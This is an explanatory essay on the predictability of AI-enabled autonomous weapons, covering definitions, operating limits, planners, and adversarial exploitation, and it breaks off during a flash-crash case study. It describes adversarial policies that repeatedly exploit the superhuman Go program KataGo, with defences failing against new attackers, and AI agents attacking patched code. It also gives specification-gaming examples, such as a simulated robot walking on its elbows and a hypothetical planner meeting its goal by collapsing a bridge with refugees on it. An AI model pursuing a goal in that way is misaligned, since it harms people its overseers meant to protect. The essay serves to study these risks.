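# Whether Autonomous Weapons Can Stay Predictable as AI Becomes More Capable

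## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to predict them

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Developers now build artificial intelligence into such weapons so that they can recognise vehicles or people in camera images. A commander who activates one needs to know beforehand what it is likely to attack, both to use it sensibly and to take responsibility for the result. People disagree about whether better AI makes a weapon's behaviour easier or harder to predict. Some argue that a weapon with a narrow job and firm limits stays predictable however advanced its software becomes. Others argue that a system becomes harder to predict as it can work out more for itself. The two sides often mean different things by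 "predictable" and "better AI".

### Definitions and examples

The usual starting point is the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs how American forces develop and use these weapons. It applies the term to any weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). Selecting means settling on a particular target, and engaging means applying force to it. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and could stop. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that a commander can switch off, which counts as autonomous because it selects and engages targets by itself while it is on. American policy does not forbid such weapons. Michael Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the often-cited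 rule requiring a human "in the loop" does not exist. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way. Its definition in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The practical difference concerns simple weapons. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, whereas the ICRC holds that autonomy does not depend on sophistication, so even a very simple device can be highly autonomous. The Defense Department's own law of war manual, which the ICRC cites, describes mines as "rudimentary" autonomous weapons.

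Autonomous weapons vary widely in sophistication. An anti-personnel landmine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. A ship's missile defence gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, detects incoming objects and fires at those that fit preset criteria. A loitering munition is a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into, which it may identify with image recognition software trained on photographs. The most sophisticated would be a weapon directed by a general-purpose AI model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which could take a goal in ordinary language and work out the steps itself.

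In 2019 nearly all the autonomous weapons in service were relatively simple. They followed written rules and attacked objects such as missiles and radars while a person watched, and the ICRC knew of none that attacked people without human authorisation. This has since changed. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut. The people who launched the drones chose the area, and AI identified the targets within it.

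CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, found that no one had yet fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself, though Russia had come closest. The Pentagon has an interest in keeping the option of fully autonomous weapons open. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic early in 2026, after the company refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in such weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. CSIS wants the new definition to cover not only drones but also the software that assigns targets to many drones at once, since such software can also select and engage targets.

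### Written rules and learned ones

In a typical air defence system, the weapon fires if an object is moving within a certain range of speeds and along a certain path. A programmer writes this rule, and anyone with the source code can read it and work out what the weapon will do for a given radar reading.

Machine learning uses examples instead of a written test. To build a tank recogniser, developers might collect thousands of images, label each one "tank" or "not a tank", and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The finished model gives each new image a score, say 94% tank, and the weapon attacks if the score passes a threshold. Nobody has written down what makes something a tank, so the developer does not know what the system has learned. For this reason, the ICRC considers the outputs of learned systems much less predictable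 than those of rule-based ones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises treaties and military policies for rarely separating the two kinds of weapon.

Training normally stops before a learned system goes into use, so an image recogniser will generally give the same answer each time it receives the same image. But some systems keep learning in the field. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach (2016) told diplomats that deploying such systems would be "foolhardy", because nobody can retest a weapon that keeps changing.

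A frozen model can still become less predictable through distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and the conditions it meets in use. Suppose developers trained the tank recogniser on aerial photographs taken in summer, and an army uses it in January, when the tanks have snow on their hulls and metal cages welded over their turrets to stop drones. The software has not changed, but the commander can no longer rely much on the error rate measured in summer. The recogniser may miss tanks or give a high score to a snow-covered tractor. Holland Michel (2021) concluded in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems will suffer failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", because their performance in use cannot always match their performance in testing. Changed conditions can make written rules fail too, but an engineer can read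 a rule to see how it will treat a new case, whereas with a learned model the engineer usually has to run it on the case to find out.

### What there is to predict

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it was designed to do, including under disturbance. Predictability is how well a specified person can say in advance what a weapon will do in specified conditions. A weapon can be very reliable but hard to predict. The ICRC's example is the landmine. A reliable mine explodes whenever enough weight presses on it, and its mechanism is easy to understand, but the soldier who buries it cannot say who will step on it or when.

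The ICRC distinguishes a narrow sense of predictability, knowing the process by which a weapon works, from a broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it in a particular place. A loitering munition that homes in on radar signals is predictable in the narrow sense because its user knows exactly which signal will set it off, but the user does not know which radar it will hit or whether civilians will be nearby. All autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree in the broad sense, because something in their surroundings triggers them. Machine learning adds uncertainty about the process as well.

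Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, frame predictability as the question "what will an AI system do?", which covers correct results as well as errors. They argued that even a system with no detectable design fault may produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted and impossible to foresee at the time of deployment. The ICRC report gives an example from a simulation. Developers gave a six-legged robot the goal of walking with as little foot contact with the ground as possible, and it learned to flip over and walk on its elbows, with no foot contact at all. Because this fully met the stated goal, the robot would have passed a reliability test.

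Predicting one attack is also different from predicting a thousand. Wallach observed that nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable. Everything else is predictable to some degree, which can in theory be expressed as a probability. Suppose a munition picks the wrong vehicle in 1% of attacks and each error is independent of the others. A thousand attacks will then produce about ten wrong choices, and usually between four and sixteen. A general can plan a campaign around that error rate, but an officer ordering a single strike beside a village knows only that the weapon will very probably choose the right vehicle. The general has aggregate predictability, which means knowing how often a weapon will act in a given way over many uses without knowing what it will do in any one of them.

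The calculation depends on the assumptions that errors are independent and that conditions stay the same. A thousand munitions running identical software have the same blind spots, so the first snowfall could multiply errors across all of them on the same day.

Claims about predictability can also be true at one level of detail but uninformative at another. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the maker of the drones used near Bakhmut, said of them, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area (quoted in Castellanos-Jankiewicz). He was confidently predicting the effect on the area, but not who would be in it.

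Predictability also depends on who is making the prediction. The developer may know a model's error rate but nothing about the place where an army will use it, while the operator may have the opposite problem. The enemy also tries to predict the weapon, which its owner wants to prevent. A gun that always fires first at the fastest object is easy for its crew to predict, but also for an attacker, who can send a fast decoy ahead of the real missile. The Department of Defense requires its weapons to "function as anticipated" against "adaptive adversaries", so the operator's predictions have to remain accurate even when an enemy is trying to make them wrong.

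Understandability is how well a person can grasp why a system did what it did. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel (2020) treated it as a separate requirement from predictability. AI should do what people expect, and do it for reasons they can understand. A system can meet either requirement without the other. After enough trials, an operator may know that a recogniser finds tanks on open ground nearly every time without knowing which image features it responds to. Conversely, people can fully understand why a landmine explodes but be unable to predict who its victim will be.

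It is less settled how far prediction depends on understanding. Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for controls on weapons, argues that users who do not sufficiently understand a system will lose predictability. This seems too strong for familiar conditions, where a long record of results may be enough, but it is more convincing for unfamiliar ones. For example, a user who knows that the recogniser relies on the outline of the turret has a reason to distrust it when cages appear on turrets, while a user who has only the record will discover the problem after the recogniser makes mistakes.

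### Three ways for AI to become more capable

An AI system's capability is how well it performs tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can perform. "More capable AI" can therefore mean different changes to a weapon, and there is no reason to expect them all to affect predictability in the same way.

The AI may simply do the same task better. For example, a new version of the tank recogniser makes three errors in a thousand where the old one made ten. The weapon has the same list of targets and the same area, and it still chooses only whether to attack. Under the test conditions, the commander can now predict the outcome with more confidence. Only evidence can show whether the improvement carries over to tanks in snow or tanks fitted with cages.

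The army may instead use the better software to give the weapon a wider task. It might add trucks and foot soldiers to the target list, move the weapon from open country into towns, and let it search for a day instead of ten minutes. The ICRC expects predictability to fall as the task and the surroundings grow more complex. It expects tighter operating limits (bounds on a weapon's target types, area, duration and number of attacks) to make the consequences easier to foresee. The Department of Defense requires senior officials to review an altered weapon again, before development and before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside an earlier approval. A better algorithm alone can trigger this review, so the department does not assume that an improved weapon will behave as its predecessor did.

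The third change is open-ended planning, in which the user supplies a goal and the system works out how to achieve it. CSIS describes a future drone that would plan its route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it. The user of a recogniser knows everything the software can do, which is to attack or hold back, but has no such list for a planner. A more capable planner can also find courses of action that a weaker one would have missed and that its user may not have thought of, as in the small example of the robot that walked on its elbows.

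Real upgrades may well combine these changes, since an army that gets a better recogniser will be tempted to trust it with more. Wallach noted that learning and improved intelligence can make a system more accurate at certain tasks but less predictable overall. Some of the disagreement over autonomous weapons probably arises because one side is thinking of a better recogniser and the other of a planner.

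### How much predictability is enough

How predictable an autonomous weapon needs to be depends on what it can destroy when a prediction fails. Wallach used the common measure of risk, the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences, to compare an autonomous platform carrying a machine gun with an autonomous system able to launch a ballistic missile. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each has a one in ten thousand chance per mission of attacking something its commander did not intend, and that such a mistake would kill ten people with the gun and a hundred thousand with the missile. The two are equally predictable, but the expected deaths per mission are 0.001 for the gun and ten for the missile. The missile system's chance of a mistake would have to fall to one in a hundred million to match the gun's risk. Wallach wanted states to prohibit autonomous systems that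 can launch weapons of mass destruction, and also thought there was a strong case for a broad ban on other autonomous weapons.

The question of whether autonomous weapons can stay predictable is too vague to settle with evidence unless it specifies a weapon, its operating limits and the harm it can do. The test is then how well the person who activates the weapon can predict what it will attack, both in a single use and over many, in the conditions it will actually meet. It also matters whether that person can still do so when the AI gets better at the same task, takes on a wider one, or begins to plan.

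## The argument that better AI can leave a weapon predictable

The case that a more capable weapon can stay predictable starts from the limits on what the weapon can do, and leaves aside how its software reaches a decision. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Operating limits bound what a weapon can do.
2. Those limits need not loosen when the AI improves.
3. Better recognition reduces errors within the limits.
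4. A weapon with more capable AI can therefore be at least as predictable as the weapon it replaces.

The conclusion applies only to an army that upgrades its software without changing the limits, and real armies may be tempted to change them.

### Support for the premises

The ICRC argues that limits on a weapon's task, its environment, and the time and area of its use make its effects easier to foresee. A narrow task leaves the weapon fewer possible actions. A simple environment has fewer things that can vary, which is one reason an aircraft's autopilot is much easier to make predictable than a self-driving car. Limits on time and area mean that the weapon's surroundings change less while it is active. Most autonomous weapons in service in 2019 had limits of this kind. They guarded ships and bases, few of them could move, and their crews mostly switched on the autonomous mode for limited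 periods.

Some limits hold no matter how good the AI is. A munition with fuel for 40 kilometres cannot strike a town 100 kilometres away. A timer can end a mission, and a counter can cap the number of attacks, without any target recognition. A limit on target type is weaker because a rule such as "attack only tanks" works only as far as the software can tell a tank from a tractor. Limits on area, duration and number of attacks therefore support the argument better than limits on target type do, provided the software that enforces them works.

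In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a work from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that better AI need not mean looser limits. He proposed that people could obtain very advanced AI as a collection of specialised services, without building a single machine that pursues broad goals of its own. Drexler accepted that the inside of a learned system is usually unreadable and may stay so. But engineers choose what information each component receives, what they train it to do, and which other components receive its output, so they can know its function without knowing how it works inside.

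A loitering munition could follow this design. Its recogniser takes in camera images and outputs a single number, the score for "tank". A separate program allows the attack only if the score is high enough and the munition is within its permitted area and time window. The army could replace the recogniser with one a hundred times larger and even harder to interpret, and it would still output only a number.

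Drexler also argued that optimising a system harder for a bounded task narrows what it can do, just as a race car cannot carry a load of passengers. This requires objectives with bounds in space, time and scope, and training that penalises wasted resources and side effects. Drexler expected skills far from a system's task to be "reliably absent", so that a translation system would be unable to guide a vehicle. That expectation does not fit the general-purpose models that developers now train on very broad data, since a single model can translate, write programs and plan a route. An army that builds a weapon around such a model cannot assume that it lacks the skills it does not need. The army can still restrict what the model receives and what its output controls, and this part of Drexler's argument does not depend on how developers train the model.

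Military tasks may also be hard to bound. *Drexler on AI Risk*, an online commentary, calls military AI an especially risky case because military goals are harder to specify than the value of an investment portfolio, and because states have a strong incentive to get ahead of rivals. Drexler also named battlefields among the places where machines that act flexibly in the physical world could be disruptive.

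The law professor Kevin Jon Heller gave a strong version of the premise about recognition in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers ever have, because sensors and AI are improving so fast. But the ICRC warns that more complex sensors and algorithms make a system less predictable, even when the software follows written rules.

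Both could be right, because a system can make fewer errors while the remaining errors become harder to anticipate. For example, an old recogniser might fail in fog, and its crew, knowing this, would not launch in fog. Its replacement might fail on one vehicle in a thousand, in any weather, for no reason anyone can find. The replacement would be more accurate, and its failures might be highly predictable in aggregate, but the crew would no longer know when to expect one.

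### The choice left to the weapon

An army lets a weapon choose its target because the weapon can sense things the operator cannot. An operator who knew which truck carried the missiles, and where it was, could fire an ordinary guided missile at it. Some uncertainty about the target is therefore the reason for using an autonomous weapon, and better engineering will not remove that uncertainty.

How much of the choice a weapon makes depends on what "selecting" a target means. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observed that most definitions of these weapons rely on the word, although there is no authoritative account of it. In military doctrine, selection is a process of narrowing down. NATO staffs start with a large pool of possible targets and filter it by political, operational, intelligence and legal criteria. Before firing, the attacking unit must confirm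 that the person or object in front of it is the target the staff approved.

Sari, a professor of international law, described three ways of dividing this work between people and a weapon. In principle a weapon could run the whole process, but this is not realistic at present, since even headquarters with far more computing power have automated only separate parts of it. At the other extreme, people choose a specific target and the weapon only flies to it. Between these extremes, people specify a class of targets and the weapon finds members of that class.

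Israel's Harpy loitering munition works in this intermediate way. Its operators send it to a defined area, where it compares the radar emissions it detects with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a match without further human confirmation. The match replaces the validation and approval that a staff would otherwise give each target. If a weapon of this type detects several matches, it may also have to rank them.

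On this analysis people and machine share the selection, and the operator can foresee only the part that people have fixed.

Information theory offers an illustration. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. If A is the weapon's act and E is the state of its environment, then:

H(A) = I(A;E) + H(A|E)

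H(A) is the operator's uncertainty about what the weapon will do. I(A;E) is how much that uncertainty would fall, on average, if the operator learned the state of the environment. H(A|E) is the uncertainty that would remain, because the weapon makes random errors or because the operator does not know its rules.

In a hypothetical case, a radar-hunting munition covers an area with four possible radar sites. The enemy will switch on one radar, and the operator has no idea which. The munition attacks the live radar 90% of the time and otherwise strikes one of the three idle sites at random. The operator's uncertainty about which site it will strike is 2 bits, of which about 1.37 come from not knowing which radar is on and 0.63 from the munition's own errors.

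Now the army installs software that never makes a mistake and follows rules that the operator knows by heart. The 0.63 bits due to error fall to zero, but the total is still 2 bits, so the operator is as unsure as before about which site the munition will strike. But the operator, who used to be 90% sure that the munition would hit a live radar, is now certain of it.

The operator can reduce uncertainty about the site only by gathering intelligence about the radars or shrinking the area. An area with two sites leaves one bit of uncertainty. An area with a single site leaves none, but then the operator has chosen the target and no longer needs an autonomous weapon. A small area also lets a commander examine every possible target before launch, which nobody can do for every vehicle in a city. If one of four sites stands next to a clinic, the commander can redraw the area to exclude it.

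Better forecasts of the environment would help, but only up to a point. The research group AI Impacts notes that in chaotic systems, a small uncertainty about the starting conditions can make exact prediction impossible for any intelligence, even where the system's statistics remain predictable. An operator may be able to estimate how much traffic a road will carry in the next hour but not predict which vehicles will be on it when the munition arrives.

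Entropy also does not measure how bad each outcome is. A munition with a 99% chance of striking a radar and a 1% chance of striking a hospital has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. A munition that is certain to strike one of four radars in an empty desert, with an equal chance for each, has an entropy of 2 bits. Any responsible commander would prefer the second munition, so low entropy does not guarantee the kind of predictability that matters most.

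### How a wider search can cancel out better recognition

An operator who cannot foresee which target a weapon will attack may still want to know what share of its attacks will hit valid targets. That share depends on the search area as well as the AI, as a worked example with invented figures shows.

Suppose an area contains 1,000 objects that a weapon might attack, and 10 of them are valid targets. The weapon detects and attacks 95% of the valid targets, which gives 9.5 correct attacks on average. It also mistakes 1% of the other 990 objects for targets and attacks them, which gives 9.9 mistaken attacks on average. Only about 49% of its attacks are on valid targets, despite the low error rate, because the other objects outnumber the targets by 99 to 1.

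Better AI then cuts misidentification to 0.1%, and the share of attacks on valid targets rises to about 91%. Encouraged by this, the army widens the search to 10,000 objects, but the larger area contains only the same 10 targets, so the share falls back to about 49%.

| Misidentification rate | Objects searched | Attacks on valid targets | Mistaken attacks | Share on valid targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
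| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |

The wider search offsets the AI's tenfold improvement at rejecting the wrong objects, so an attack is only as likely to hit an intended target as it was with the original weapon. Searching more widely may still be worthwhile, because the army covers far more ground and each object that is not a target runs a tenth of the risk it ran before.

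The operator also needs to know roughly how many valid targets the area contains. If the enemy moved all ten out overnight, the improved weapon would still make one attack on average in the original area, and any attack would be a mistake. The operator could not learn this from the manufacturer's error rate, even if that rate were accurate.

A cap on the number of attacks is useful here because it does not rely on an estimate. A weapon with two warheads can make at most two mistaken attacks, even if snow or an unfamiliar vehicle multiplies its error rate. The commander can therefore state in advance the most mistakes one weapon can make, although the cap does not raise the share of attacks that hit valid targets.

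### Planners whose moves nobody can foretell

The argument is harder to make for a planner, which works out its own course of action, than for a recogniser, which only decides whether each object is a target. An editor once rejected a story by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge about a human with amplified intelligence, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Theorists have since named after Vinge the idea that people cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do.

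Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play just as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict its moves, even though they had written the program and knew it would play to win.

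Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argued by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could predict its decisions could make the same ones and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy also suggested a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. If that is right, each improvement to a weapon's planner could make its commander worse at predicting what the weapon will do.

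The proof is narrower than this suggests. It covers systems smarter than any person, and it rules out accurately predicting all of their decisions, but not predicting some of them. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. The proof also matters little for a recogniser, which can only trigger an attack or hold back. Arbital makes an exception for very simple, closed domains. Noughts and crosses is presumably one, since people already know the best play and no machine can improve on it.

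A planner with a broad military task does not work in a domain like that. It also does not have to be smarter than people to surprise them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a less competent system may search options that people find hard to handle, much as the simulated robot found a way to walk on its elbows.

Developers can run a planner in simulation and watch what it does. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this, since the builders of a superhuman chess program give up only the ability to predict its moves without a machine's help. But the simulation has to include the situation the planner will meet, and the operator of an autonomous weapon usually does not know that situation in detail.

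The stronger reply is that people can set bounds on what a system will cause without predicting its actions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes" (quoted in Yampolskiy). Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, but they had good reason to expect it to win. In another of Arbital's examples, a novice playing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. The novice can know this without understanding chess, because the program has no arm. People can get similar assurances about a weapon from the size of its fuel tank and the number of warheads it carries.

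Confidence that a planner will reach its goal is less reassuring in war than in chess, because a commander also cares about what happens on the way. The ICRC compares a system that has learned by trial and error to a drop of water landing on top of an unknown mountain. An observer can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not which route it will take or what will happen along it. A planner given the goal of stopping a convoy might do so by collapsing a bridge with refugees on it.

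Arbital explains that when Deep Blue makes a move an observer thought unlikely, the observer should raise their estimate of how well it will do, because it has probably found a strong move they missed. A surprising move by a capable military planner would likewise suggest that it has found a better way to reach its goal as written. That goal may omit things the commander took for granted, such as sparing the refugees.

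Physical bounds avoid this problem because they do not depend on how anyone words the goal, but they are coarse. They might keep all damage within 20 kilometres of the launch point, but the bridge may be only five kilometres away. They also weaken as the planner gains more ways to act. A chess program with a robot arm could knock over the board. Similarly, a planner that can send radio messages, direct other drones or request artillery fire can cause harm far beyond the range of its own fuel and warheads.

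The reply therefore works when a planner has few means of acting and its commander has considered the worst it could do within its limits and is prepared to accept that. When a planner has many means of acting, these limits only rule out certain disasters, and the commander still cannot say which of the remaining outcomes to expect.

### The comparison with human soldiers

Commanders have always depended on soldiers whose actions they cannot fully foresee, so it may seem inconsistent to object to the same unpredictability in machines.

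Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, made a version of this comparison in an online post opposing efforts to ban autonomous weapons. In Bogosian's account, soldiers learn to fight as a mechanical procedure rather than weighing the ethics of each killing. They memorise their rules of engagement, which Bogosian calls "an algorithm" for when they may use deadly force. In an artillery strike, an observer requests fire on certain coordinates, a fire direction centre checks them for danger to civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew fires at the angle it receives. Replacing some of the soldiers in such an army with machines would change it less than critics suppose.

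Heller puts more weight on how badly people follow rules. Fatigue, stress, anger and bias distort soldiers' judgement in combat. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring information from the ship's combat system that the aircraft was climbing, not descending. Heller wants people to make the important decisions before the fighting starts, when they have time to think. They would choose a lawful target or class of targets and certify that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers.

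The comparison does answer the objection about missing information. A commander who sends a patrol to find and destroy a radar does not know which radar the patrol will find. I(A;E), the uncertainty from not knowing the environment, can be as large for the patrol as for a munition with the same orders. Anyone who delegates the choice of a target accepts that uncertainty, so it cannot be an objection to machines in particular.

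It does less to answer the objection about planners, which concerns H(A|E), the uncertainty that would remain even if the commander knew all the facts on the ground. To predict what a patrol will do, the commander can draw on shared training and on being human too. Soldiers make many mistakes, but most are ones another person can imagine making, whereas the ICRC observes that image recognition systems make mistakes a human never would.

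Heller's evidence mainly shows that people are prone to error, but error-prone people can still be fairly predictable. If tired sentries tend to fire too early, their commander can expect this and shorten the shifts. Heller also argues that autonomous weapons merely execute targeting rules that people have given them. But according to a passage Heller quotes in support, a machine follows its programming whether or not anyone could have foreseen what it does, so following human rules doesn't guarantee predictability.

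Bogosian's view raises a similar difficulty. Bogosian expects a machine that reasons as well as a soldier to be just as sceptical of strange and apparently unlawful orders, and warns against imagining it as "a computer with a predictable response to adversarial inputs". Such a machine might be harder for an enemy to trick, but it would also depart from the drilled, rule-following behaviour that made soldiers and machines look alike.

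Heller's proposal to certify weapons against human performance is more useful than the general comparison because it calls for evidence about a particular mission. An army could give a radar-hunting munition and a trained crew the same search area and count each one's mistakes. Certifying a planner this way would be much harder, because the certifiers would first have to decide which situations to test, and the planner might respond to a new situation with a course of action it never showed in testing.

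## Whether opponents push weapons towards unpredictability

A certificate records how a weapon performed against the opponents it faced in testing. A wartime enemy will study the weapon and change tactics to defeat it, and the army will change the weapon in response. So even if engineers can build a predictable weapon, armies may come under pressure to give up that predictability.

### Aguirre's argument

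The physicist Anthony Aguirre made this case in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on such weapons. The argument has five steps:

1. Commanders want to know when a weapon will act, against which targets, and how.
2. When autonomous weapons fight each other, an enemy who can predict a weapon can exploit it.
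3. Designers therefore have a reason to replace clear, simple rules with flexibility and improvisation, which make the weapon more effective but harder for its own side to predict.
4. Each side also gains by reacting faster than the other.
5. The weapons end up reacting to each other in ways that nobody can foresee, and too fast for people to intervene.

Aguirre expects unpredictability to "increase with better AI rather than decrease" and fears that armies will come to see any built-in restraint as a weakness the enemy can use.

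Opponents also put pressure on operating limits. An enemy who learns that a munition searches for ten minutes can keep its vehicles under cover for longer than that. The army using the munition then has a reason to extend the search to an hour, which weakens the premise that limits need not loosen as AI improves.

The third step is the most open to question because it assumes that a weapon can't become harder for the enemy to predict without also becoming harder for its owner to predict.

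### A pursuit game with two choices

Suppose an interceptor drone guards a depot that an attacking drone can approach from the left or the right. Both drones commit to a side at the same moment. If they choose the same side, the interceptor stops the attacker; otherwise, the attacker gets through.

An interceptor that always goes left loses every time to an attacker who knows this and goes right. If the interceptor instead goes left with probability p, the attacker gets through with probability p by going right and 1 − p by going left. An attacker who knows p can choose the side with the better odds. If p is 0.7, for example, the attacker gets through 70% of the time by going right. The interceptor's best choice is p = 0.5, which limits the attacker to 50%.

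*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a player's exploitability as how much better the best possible opponent does against that player than against perfect play. Here, perfect play lets the attacker through half the time. The interceptor that always goes left has an exploitability of 0.5, the one that goes left 70% of the time has 0.2, and the one that chooses evenly has 0.

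The commander of the evenly randomising interceptor can no longer predict which way it will go in a given attack, but still knows that it will always go left or right. The commander also knows that about 50 out of 100 attacks will get through, and usually between 40 and 60.

Randomising also makes results over many engagements easier for the commander to predict, although each move becomes harder to predict. When the interceptor always went left, its commander knew every move but could not foresee the results, because they depended on whether the attacker had noticed the habit. Randomising fixes the odds at 50% whatever the attacker knows.

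This loss of predictability is milder than the one Aguirre describes, because a coin toss has known odds and needs no AI, while nobody knows the odds for a weapon that improvises its own responses. But a situation with two choices is easy to analyse, and combat offers far more. The board game Go falls in between, with fixed rules and about 10^172 possible positions. That is too many for anyone to compute perfect play, so a Go program must have weak spots somewhere.

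### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself and is far better than any human. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker practised against a copy of KataGo that no longer learned. It could run KataGo's network on any position to see what KataGo would probably do, but could not inspect the network's internal numbers.

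The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers then added a hand-written rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a different trick. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the attacker builds a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo did not detect the danger in time, and typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. Giving KataGo more time to look ahead helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of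 50 games at ten million search steps per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

The attacker is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, KataGo's developer explained that these rings rarely arise when the program plays itself, so it encounters too few to learn how to handle them. Although KataGo had been public since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

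In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to KataGo's training. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

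| Program | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with attack positions added, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | New "gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with more attack positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
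| The same program | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same program | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against at least one new attacker, though the 4% result shows that training and deeper search together can make some attacks much harder. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any attack that stays the same. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had already met. It was still vulnerable to variations that look trivial to a human, such as a ring of a different shape.

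*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) found a similar pattern in software security. AI agents defending a program changed its code in 117 rounds, and the attacking agents won 115 of them. In one round, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found a way around it. Many of the rounds came from the same continuing sessions, so they are not 117 independent tests.

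These results show that a system can perform very well on average and still fail in ways an opponent can provoke almost at will. A recogniser that misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand during testing might fail nearly every time on a pattern that an enemy has learned to paint on a roof. The test result would be accurate, but the commander could not use it to predict how the recogniser would perform against that pattern.

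They also complicate Aguirre's third step. KataGo has the flexibility that is supposed to protect a weapon from exploitation, and people cannot foresee its moves, yet the attacker could repeatedly steer it into the same blunder. An army that gives up simple rules may therefore lose its ability to predict the weapon without denying that ability to the enemy.

The attackers had advantages that a wartime enemy may lack. They could practise against an exact copy for as long as they liked, and the training behind the 97.3% result used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. An enemy who meets a weapon a few times and never captures one would have a much harder time finding such a weakness.

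### Automated systems that react to each other

Automated systems can also produce results that neither side intended. The best-documented case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Schapiro (2010), then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that the Dow Jones index lost 573 points, about 5.5%, in five minutes.

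The staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, published joint findings that September, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduced an edited summary. On an afternoon when traders were already nervous, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells very rapidly, took many of the contracts and resold them, increasingly to each other. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

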